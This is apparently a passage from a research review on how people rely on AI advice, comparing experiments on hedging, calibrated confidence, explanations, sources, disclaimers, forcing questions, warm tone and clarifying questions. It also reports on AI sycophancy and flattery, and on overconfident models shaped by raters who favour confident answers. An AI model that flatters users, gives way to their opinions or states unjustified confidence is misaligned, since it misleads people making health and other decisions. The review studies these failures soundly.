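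In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident when the model wrote that it was surer, as they should be, but also when the explanation was longer. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (0.54) than with only the answer and the statement of confidence (0.57). If a chatbot says it is unsure about a question on ibuprofen and then adds a long explanation, the explanation may undo some of the effect of admitting doubt.

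Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Here readers were better calibrated and better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but they answered no more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not have a better one. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the internet, which may explain why doubt improved their answers.

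An AI's answer can convey confidence even when it doesn't state any. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier research in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers with phrases such as "I'm certain". In the paper's own experiment, bilingual people saw hard geography questions and only the beginning of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied heavily on confident phrases in all the languages tested, and they ignored expressions of doubt more often in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, but this gives readers little extra protection against overreliance because they discount the hedges.

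People may also not infer that a system that declines to answer when unsure should be more confident in the answers it does give. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people did not perceive a system as more confident in its definite answers when it sometimes refused. Refusing may prevent some errors without making the remaining answers more convincing.

### When confidence matches the errors

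In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI's expressed doubt was unrelated to its errors. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested both confidence that matched the AI's errors and confidence that was reversed. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. After each answer, they saw a simulated AI's answer and whether it was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight of the 20, its confidence was "calibrated", meaning high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, the researchers reversed this pattern, and on the other five, the AI was moderately confident.

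Between the first answer and the final one, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 on the reversed ones. (The summary of the study gives these gains as "+20%" and "+2%", but they are differences in the share of puzzles solved.)

The AI's stated confidence affected how people responded to both right and wrong advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured whether people who were wrong at first kept their answer or switched after seeing right advice. A score of 1 means that both were equally common, and a higher score means that people kept their answer more often. The score was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident, so people usually rejected right advice if the AI sounded doubtful. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they usually kept their answer, but less often if the AI was highly confident. The score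 for giving up a right answer was 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with low confidence. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so ignoring right advice was probably a more common mistake than giving up a right answer.

Every participant saw a mix of calibrated and reversed cases, so the experiment did not compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. People tended to follow the confidence label, so they did well in the cases where it was calibrated. Reversed confidence is also an extreme fault, and it differs from that of a typical overconfident chatbot, which sounds sure of almost everything. The calibrated and reversed cases involved different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

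*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether a model's own uncertainty is good enough for deciding where to put hedges. It used recordings of a game in which a person describes pieces of a pattern and an AI picks them from a set of 24. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI may choose the wrong one. The study's 210 participants read these conversations, usually without seeing the AI's board, and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and whether they would step in.

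With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. Poelitz and colleagues then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt only to messages about wrong moves. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The descriptions helped, but the researchers attribute more of the improvement to the expressions of doubt.

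A real system has to estimate which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed the same hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people paid attention to them but made no better decisions. That uncertainty distinguished wrong moves from right ones barely better than chance, with a discrimination score of about 0.55. In tests of three models, uncertainty rose when instructions were vague. It hardly rose when there were similar pieces to confuse, even though these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Similarly, a chatbot might hedge when the woman's question is vague but not when it has mixed up two drugs with similar names.

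Participants in this study only said what they would do, and their answers had no consequences. Still, the contrast between the two sets of hedges suggests that the main obstacle to calibrated reliance is often the quality of the hedges rather than people's reluctance to heed them.

### Which claims are doubtful, and why

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show which parts of an AI's answer are doubtful. They gave 192 people eight medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' study, with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red.

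| Confidence information | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of claims and arguments | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Marks on single words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Marks on words raised agreement from 67% to 73% overall, and people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. No design improved accuracy. The marks showed how unsure the model was about which word to write next, which doesn't establish whether a claim is true. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so a false answer may have had few red words and looked as though someone had checked it. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, cite a study of programmers that fits this explanation. Marks on code likely to be wrong made programmers more efficient,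 but marks based on the model's word probabilities did not.

The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without confidence information. They were also less confident in their own answers. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its doubts instead of checking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". Since the designs differed in appearance and in how they estimated doubt, the diagram itself may have caused the effect, regardless of its level of detail.

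Holstein and colleagues studied a different distinction, between uncertainty that more data could reduce and uncertainty inherent in the question. For example, a chatbot's answer about a herbal mixture may be uncertain because the chatbot has little information on the mixture, which is the first kind, or because patients react to it differently, which is the second.

In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's price range for each and could then revise their estimates. The researchers told half of them that the width of the range reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge, and the other half that it reflected natural variation in prices. People moved less towards the AI's estimate when the range was wider, but which explanation they were given made no significant difference. The study has no separate results for right and wrong advice because price estimates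 differ in how accurate they are. However, the researchers had made the AI's estimates less accurate when the range was wider, so people were correct to rely on them less.

A second experiment with another 80 people compared a price range alone with a range plus separate ratings for the two kinds of doubt. On average, people moved 48% of the way to the AI's estimate with the range alone and 45% with the ratings, which was not a significant difference. But in an exploratory analysis, those who saw the ratings rejected the advice outright more often when doubt was high. They moved 88% of the way when both ratings were "very low" and 18% when both were "very high".

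Knowing why an AI is unsure may help users more in deciding what to do next than in deciding how far to follow its advice. If the chatbot simply lacks information about the herbal mixture, the woman should ask a pharmacist. If patients' reactions vary, the pharmacist may not know how she will react either, and a blood test would be more useful. The people pricing houses had nobody else to ask, so the experiments could not show this benefit.

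### Does hedging lower all reliance?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, doubt expressed at random improved participants' accuracy without lowering it on the questions the AI got right. This counts against the objection that stating doubt makes people follow a system less whether it is right or wrong. It also counts against the usual reply, that doubt helps only if the system expresses it when it is more likely to be wrong.

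Comparing individual answers within each group gives the objection more support. In the group that saw impersonal doubt, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy from 93% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when it was wrong.

Whether random hedges help overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, *L* the accuracy lost when it hedges a right answer and *G* the accuracy gained when it hedges a wrong one. Random hedges help only if

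(1 − *a*) × *G* > *a* × *L*, or *a* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

For impersonal doubt, *G* is about 15 points and *L* about 12, so expressing doubt helps only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person doubt, that limit is about 69%. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, which made it unusually easy for random doubt to help.

A more accurate system has to concentrate its hedges on its wrong answers. If it is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for each wrong one. Based on the first-person figures, it would have to hedge its wrong answers about eight times as often as its right ones to break even. If it hedged 80% of its wrong answers, it could hedge no more than about 10% of its right ones. That would give it a discrimination score of about 0.85, while the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested scored 0.75 to 0.78. Newer models may do better.

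These estimates are rough because the differences in Kim and colleagues' data have wide margins of error. People might also take a hedge more seriously from a system that rarely hedges. The calculation also counts both mistakes as equally bad. For the woman on warfarin, wrongly taking ibuprofen is 100 times as bad as wrongly going without it, so with the same figures, hedging every reassurance would be worthwhile. A system's expressions of doubt need to match its errors most closely when it is accurate, needlessly rejecting its answer is harmful and the user can't easily check.

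### Learning to correct for overconfidence

Well-calibrated confidence would matter less if people learned to discount an overconfident system. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 answers from an AI about which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation. The AI stated its confidence in each answer, and people said whether they thought the answer was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could only go by the AI's confidence. Depending on the group, that confidence matched the AI's accuracy, was too high, was too low or was reversed.

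People quickly learned to reject the overconfident AI's wrong answers. They accepted 62% of them in the first ten trials but 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. With well-matched confidence, they went from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 18%, and from 72% of right answers to 90%. People found reversed confidence much harder to learn from. They still accepted 35% of wrong answers at the end, and 44% of people in this group never learned to do much better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

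Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI states confidence *c*, a person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log[*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)].

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to changes in its confidence. After each trial, she adjusts both in proportion to her error. At the start, people using the overconfident AI took "60% confident" to mean about a 70% chance of being right. By the end, *b* had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8, so they took the same statement to mean about 32%.

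The conditions were ideal for learning because people got immediate feedback and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. People can correct for confidence that is always too high if it still varies with accuracy, but not if it hardly varies. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

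A few confident errors can make people rely too little on an AI whose confidence is otherwise well calibrated. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes an experiment in which people bet on whether an AI was right. One group saw ten answers with well-calibrated confidence, then five confident errors, then 45 more well-calibrated answers. After the errors, this group continued to bet less and was worse at judging when the AI was right.

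Telling people that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated is quicker than letting them discover it, but the warning may lower their trust even when it shouldn't. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people trusted an AI's predictions less after learning that it was overconfident. Those who learned that an AI was underconfident also trusted its predictions less, with average ratings of 4.42 instead of 4.99. This was a mistake, because an underconfident AI is right more often than its stated confidence indicates. They may have understood only that something was wrong with the system.

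### Users' preference for confident systems

AI companies have a commercial reason not to let their systems express doubt. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person doubt lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but impersonal doubt did not lower it (3.36). One participant complained that the system with first-person doubt was too "non-committal" to trust.

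The puzzle solvers in Fregosi and colleagues' study rated the usefulness of advice on a four-point scale. Highly confident advice scored 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87, a gap of 0.61. The gap between calibrated and reversed confidence was only 0.12. How confident the AI sounded therefore affected these ratings about five times as much as whether its confidence was justified.

This preference may also influence training if, as *The Polite Liar* argues, the people who rate answers favour confident ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that raters also reward long explanations. In their experiment, long explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. A model trained to state calibrated confidence may get lower ratings from users.

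Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause of overconfident answers. A model writes one word at a time, so once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be an argument for that answer. If so, changing the raters would not be enough. The developer might have to make the model estimate its confidence before it writes the explanation, as the researchers did when they matched wording to confidence.

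In one experiment cited by Fregosi and colleagues, people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This is plausible where people underuse good advice, as they did in Zonca and colleagues' moving-dots experiment. But exaggerated confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Users who get regular feedback will probably learn to discount the exaggeration, but users who don't, such as most people with medical questions, have no protection when the system is wrong.

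Users may prefer confident answers less strongly when a system expresses doubt rarely and accurately. The system that people disliked in Kim and colleagues' study hedged half its answers at random, so they had some reason to find it unhelpful. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of a music recommender in which accurate statements of confidence increased trust the most, without encouraging overreliance. However, a bad song does little harm, and people may be less tolerant of an uncertain answer when they are in pain and want to know whether they can take a pill.

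To learn whether a hedge works, developers need to measure how often people follow right and wrong answers, because satisfaction ratings can favour the less protective design. If a company had chosen between Kim and colleagues' two wordings based on how much users wanted to return, it would have picked the impersonal one, even though that wording had no significant effect on accuracy.

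## Experiments on explanations, sources, warnings, pauses and tone

Besides expressions of doubt, designers can add reasons, links to sources, warnings, steps that slow people down, questions before the answer and a friendly tone to an AI system's answers. Any of these can make people follow advice more or less often. A feature helps people tell right advice from wrong only if it widens the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

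### Explanations and sources

Users should be able to check an answer's reasoning from an explanation and its facts from a source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

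| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

When answers came without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase looks larger for right answers, but the difference was not significant.

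The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph each time. This may be why the explanations helped so little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is whether it seems coherent to a reader, from its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence. Even a faithful explanation would not be enough, because a reader would still have to spot the flaw in the reasoning.

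Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

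Sources did better. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw links but opened none and 20% when there were no links. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the benefit of opening one may be smaller than these differences.

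Opening links increased the time people spent on a question from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. The extra minute would be worthwhile for the woman on warfarin, but only if the links were reliable. The experiment used real, relevant links, but Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Links also made people more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong (5.4 instead of 4.9 on a seven-point scale), so poor links could do harm even if nobody opened them.

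Asking a chatbot to check its own answer seems to help people less than opening a source. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Its first response was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. The researchers then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked a source.

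### Warnings, highlighted words and missing answers

A general warning may at least prompt people to think before they accept an answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning with two more elaborate designs. They randomly assigned 400 people to four groups, which saw the same kind of advice from GPT-4o in different forms:

- The control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation.
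- The second group saw the same text with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information".
- In the third group's version, red shading marked the words that the model had been least sure of choosing.
- The fourth group saw an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer itself.

All participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice, which was good about as often as bad. On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice behaved as follows.

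| Form of advice | Switched to good advice | Switched to bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

(The column for bad advice includes people whose first answer was also wrong, so it does not match the RSR of other studies.)

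Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced switching to bad advice. Switching to good advice also appears to have fallen, by 14 points with highlighting and 8 with implicit answers, but neither change was significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two kinds of switching. No design significantly changed final accuracy compared with plain advice.

The disclaimer's improvement only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues did not correct for having made 36 comparisons with the control group across the two tasks. About two of 36 would reach significance by chance alone, so the result for the disclaimer is weaker than it looks.

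The disclaimer's effect also didn't carry over to the jars. When the advice was plain, 91% of people moved at least slightly towards good advice and 85% towards bad advice. With the disclaimer, the figures were 91% and 78%, which was not a significant change. This may be because people who heed a reminder to verify can reread a logic question but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, the disclaimer worked in the same way as expressions of doubt placed at random.

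On the jar task, people in the fourth group saw the steps of a calculation without its result. Only 57% of them moved towards bad advice, but only 67% moved towards good advice. Many seem to have ignored the advice because using it took too much effort. This group also spent almost twice as long on the advice as the control group did, relative to the time spent on their first estimates. The disclaimer added almost no time, but people rated all three altered forms of the advice as less helpful than the plain form.

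Warnings may become less effective as people see them repeatedly. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded, as operators did with the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, or varying it within the conversation. Each participant in their experiment saw only four pieces of advice, too few for anyone to tire of a warning. In AI medical advice, the problem is instead that warnings have almost disappeared.

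### Pauses for thought

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice, for example by making people wait before they saw it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that forcing reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did in this work, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

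In most research on forcing, people judge a single recommendation. Ghosh and colleagues studied longer tasks, in which 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing and the draft based on it. Each person completed five, such as analysing nearly 1,000 words of app reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

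Before giving their final feedback, one group had to choose a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. A second group had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers then read the feedback to check whether each person had identified the error or correctly found none.

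People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but they did significantly better only than people who answered the what-if question, who accepted the most. They did not do significantly better than the control group. The main results therefore support a narrower claim than the abstract's, which is that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

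An appendix seems to contradict even the narrower claim. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. However, the accompanying text presents the low figure as a sign that the assumptions question reduced mistakes. The appendix also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the main results show lower accuracy on them.

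The most likely explanation is that the appendix analysis counted mistakes where it should have counted correct judgments, although Ghosh and colleagues do not say so. Subtracting the appendix figures from 100% gives an accuracy of 67% for the assumptions question, 58% for both questions, 48% for the control group and 42% for the what-if question. This is the same order as in the main results.

If this reading is right, the assumptions question probably helped, but it is unclear whether it was better than no question. One comparison with the control group, reported in the appendix, is highly significant (p = 0.002), but another, which corrects for multiple comparisons, is not significant (p = 0.33). Dropouts also left 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group. If impatient people were more likely to leave the assumptions group, those who remained would have been more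 careful from the start.

The study gives better evidence that the content of a forcing question matters. The what-if question made people think about an imagined failure, so they could answer it well without noticing the real one. The assumptions question directed their attention back to what the task had specified. In separate interviews, one participant who didn't know where to begin checking reread a step after this prompt and realised that the AI had assumed access to information the task did not provide.

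People were poor judges of which question helped. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, though the combination did not reduce overreliance further. The abstract also says that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the ratings did not differ significantly. None of the questions significantly increased the overall mental effort people reported, so forcing need not be as unpopular as it was in earlier work.

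### Questions that the chatbot asks first

Chatbots increasingly ask users for missing information before answering. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with medical questions often didn't know what information the model needed, so such questions from the chatbot could prevent serious mistakes. But they may also make people feel that the chatbot has understood them and that they no longer need to check its answer.

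Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people and everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Each scenario set three firm requirements, such as installation within a week. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and followed their choices in its answer. For the other half, it answered immediately and chose between the options at random. Each person saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one, such as by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

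| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, although general trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly between the two groups. Part of the rise was a real benefit, because better-tailored answers made some requests for changes unnecessary. Preference for another option prompted such requests in 11% of cases with the questions and 19% without them. But the tailoring did not correct the broken requirements.

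People who were asked questions accepted more wrong answers mainly when the error was in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of those answers and 43% of answers with an error elsewhere, close to the 39% in the group without questions. They may have felt that the chatbot had dealt with a topic by asking about it, or they may have read a paragraph less critically because it reflected their own choice. Zheng and colleagues did not separate these explanations. If a chatbot asks the woman whether she prefers tablets or capsules and then recommends ibuprofen tablets, she may be less likely to notice that it has ignored the warfarin she mentioned.

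People also often failed to act on their suspicions. At the end, the researchers described each error and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 90% of cases, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Some may have imagined their suspicions in hindsight, but if the suspicions were real, a feature that only makes people uneasy about an answer would prevent few mistakes.

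Anyone could find these errors by comparing the answer with a short list of requirements. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found an error of this kind, and only one found a factual error that contradicted a source. The effect on factual errors, which are harder to find, is therefore unknown.

### Warm and conversational chatbots

A warm tone might make advice seem less risky and people less critical of it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. Some people saw a neutral answer, while others saw the same information with emojis and emotional words, beginning with "Amazing question!". Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages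 they visited.

The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). For example, someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two-in-three chance with the warm one. Warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreement with a right answer, though this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The two estimates are so similar that warmth probably increased agreement in general, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy.

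Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, so giving everyone a search button did little for those who most needed one.

People who checked answers with another AI source were more accurate, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which web pages conflict or only seem to give the answer, so ordinary searches may help more with other questions.

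*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State in which Liao and Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. The assistant gave each person false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question.

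Some participants could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, while others had to click it before they could continue. A third group saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, and a fourth had no way to verify. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone did not reduce it. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, a higher proportion than opened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. However, they had only one answer to check and might not have kept clicking if there had been many.

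Every answer in the Penn State experiment was false, so it can't show whether a conversational style also makes people accept good health advice. This matters because people might ignore a correct warning that sounds cold and bureaucratic. The experiment also can't show how people would respond if the verification tool rejected a correct answer.

Human-like presentation does not always increase trust. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Research on presenting chatbots as companions also found mixed effects on reliance. One reason for the inconsistency may be that people already find chatbots friendly. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the "neutral" chatbot scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7,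 so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one.

"Human-like" also covers several features, such as emojis, compliments, a human name and remarks about the user's situation, and each may affect people differently. The experiment with the warm chatbot changed several of these at once, so a designer can't tell from it whether removing the emojis would be enough.

### Flattery and agreement

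The warm chatbot praised every question as "amazing", so flattery may have contributed to its effect. Blandfort and Pawar measured sycophancy, a more serious form of flattery in which a system gives way to a user's opinion.

Sycophancy is especially hard to detect because people seldom check what they already believe. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people failed to fact-check results that confirmed their beliefs. In their own experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. If the woman tells a chatbot that she is fairly sure ibuprofen is safe for her and it agrees, its answer seems like a second reason to believe so, but it only repeats what she said.

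A person whose chatbot confirms her mistake might have corrected herself if it had disagreed or stayed silent. RAIR and RSR would not capture this harm because they exclude cases of initial agreement, which made up 13% of the logic cases in Bo and colleagues' experiment. To detect it, researchers could compare how often people correct their own mistakes when a system agrees with them, when it doesn't, and when they have no system.

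When a system changes its answers too easily when challenged, users may sometimes notice that it is unreliable. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study lost confidence when ChatGPT changed its answer. One said that its inconsistent answers to simple questions made it less trustworthy. But users see this only if they challenge the system, and they have little reason to challenge an answer they like.

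### The features compared

The table shows the share of advice that people followed without each feature and with it. The studies used different tasks and defined following advice differently, so the two middle columns can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Feature | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost in time or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Followed more: 78% to 83% | Followed more: 67% to 78% | No significant extra time; people were more confident and asked fewer follow-up questions |
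| Sources, without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Followed less: 78% to 68% | Followed more: 67% to 73% | 11 to 30 seconds more per question; people rated the answers more highly |
| Disclaimer, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | Followed less: 56% to 44% (borderline) | 66% to 71% (not significant) | Almost no extra time; rated less helpful |
| Disclaimer, jar estimates (Bo and colleagues) | 85% to 78% (not significant) | No change: 91% | Almost no extra time; rated less helpful |
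| Highlighted words, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | Followed less: 56% to 38% | 66% to 52% (not significant) | More time; lower ratings for accuracy and helpfulness |
| Implicit answer, jar estimates (Bo and colleagues) | Followed less: 85% to 57% | Followed less: 91% to 67% | Nearly twice the relative time; rated less helpful |
| Question about the AI's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Followed less than with a what-if question; unclear against no question | No significant difference | No significant extra mental effort |
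| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | Followed more: 39% to 52% | Followed more: 61% to 76% | 26 seconds less reading; higher satisfaction |
| Warm tone (Yazan and colleagues) | Followed more: odds about doubled | Odds nearly doubled (borderline) | Not reported |
| Conversational delivery (McVerry) | Seemed more credible | Not tested | Not reported |
| Verification button (McVerry) | Trust fell among people who clicked | Not tested | One extra step |

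## Trials that follow dependence and skill over time

An hour-long experiment can show that someone follows wrong advice, but not that they have become overdependent. Suppose researchers find in such an experiment that the woman on warfarin accepts whatever her chatbot tells her about medicines and never opens the leaflet. They can't tell whether she stopped reading leaflets because of the chatbot or never read them in the first place.

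Researchers would need to test users without the chatbot before and after months of use, and compare them with a similar group who had no chatbot, because people forget things and change their habits even without one. Repeating the final test a few weeks later would also help, since someone who does badly on the first day without a familiar tool may only be out of practice.

### Acting on advice weeks later

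In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what people did in the weeks after talking to a chatbot. The researchers, most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly represented the UK population. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. For participants discussing a problem, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete advice and whether they included personal information about the participant.

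Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two changes made no reliable difference.

Nobody observed whether participants followed the advice. Some may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A person who was already planning to see her doctor could also truthfully say that she had followed advice to do so. The trial had no group of people with similar problems who talked to a friend or to nobody, so it can't show how many would have done the same anyway. The gap between the two groups is also hard to interpret, because the chatbot gave more advice in conversations about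 problems, which gave people more chances to follow some of it.

Even if the reports were accurate, most of this behaviour would not count as overreliance. A person who follows a chatbot's suggestion to go for a walk after lunch has not relied on it too much, even if the walk does her no good. The participants also saw almost no bad advice, because an automatic filter checked every message and replaced any that it judged harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand, they found that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The trial therefore could not measure whether participants would have rejected bad advice.

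Luettgau and colleagues were more concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice, and the researchers suggest that people may misjudge where an AI system is competent. The evidence for this is limited. People may check important advice more carefully and still follow it if it passes the check. The estimate also leaned towards less following at higher stakes (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.01), and few conversations involved very high stakes. However, the researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, and most people still said they followed it.

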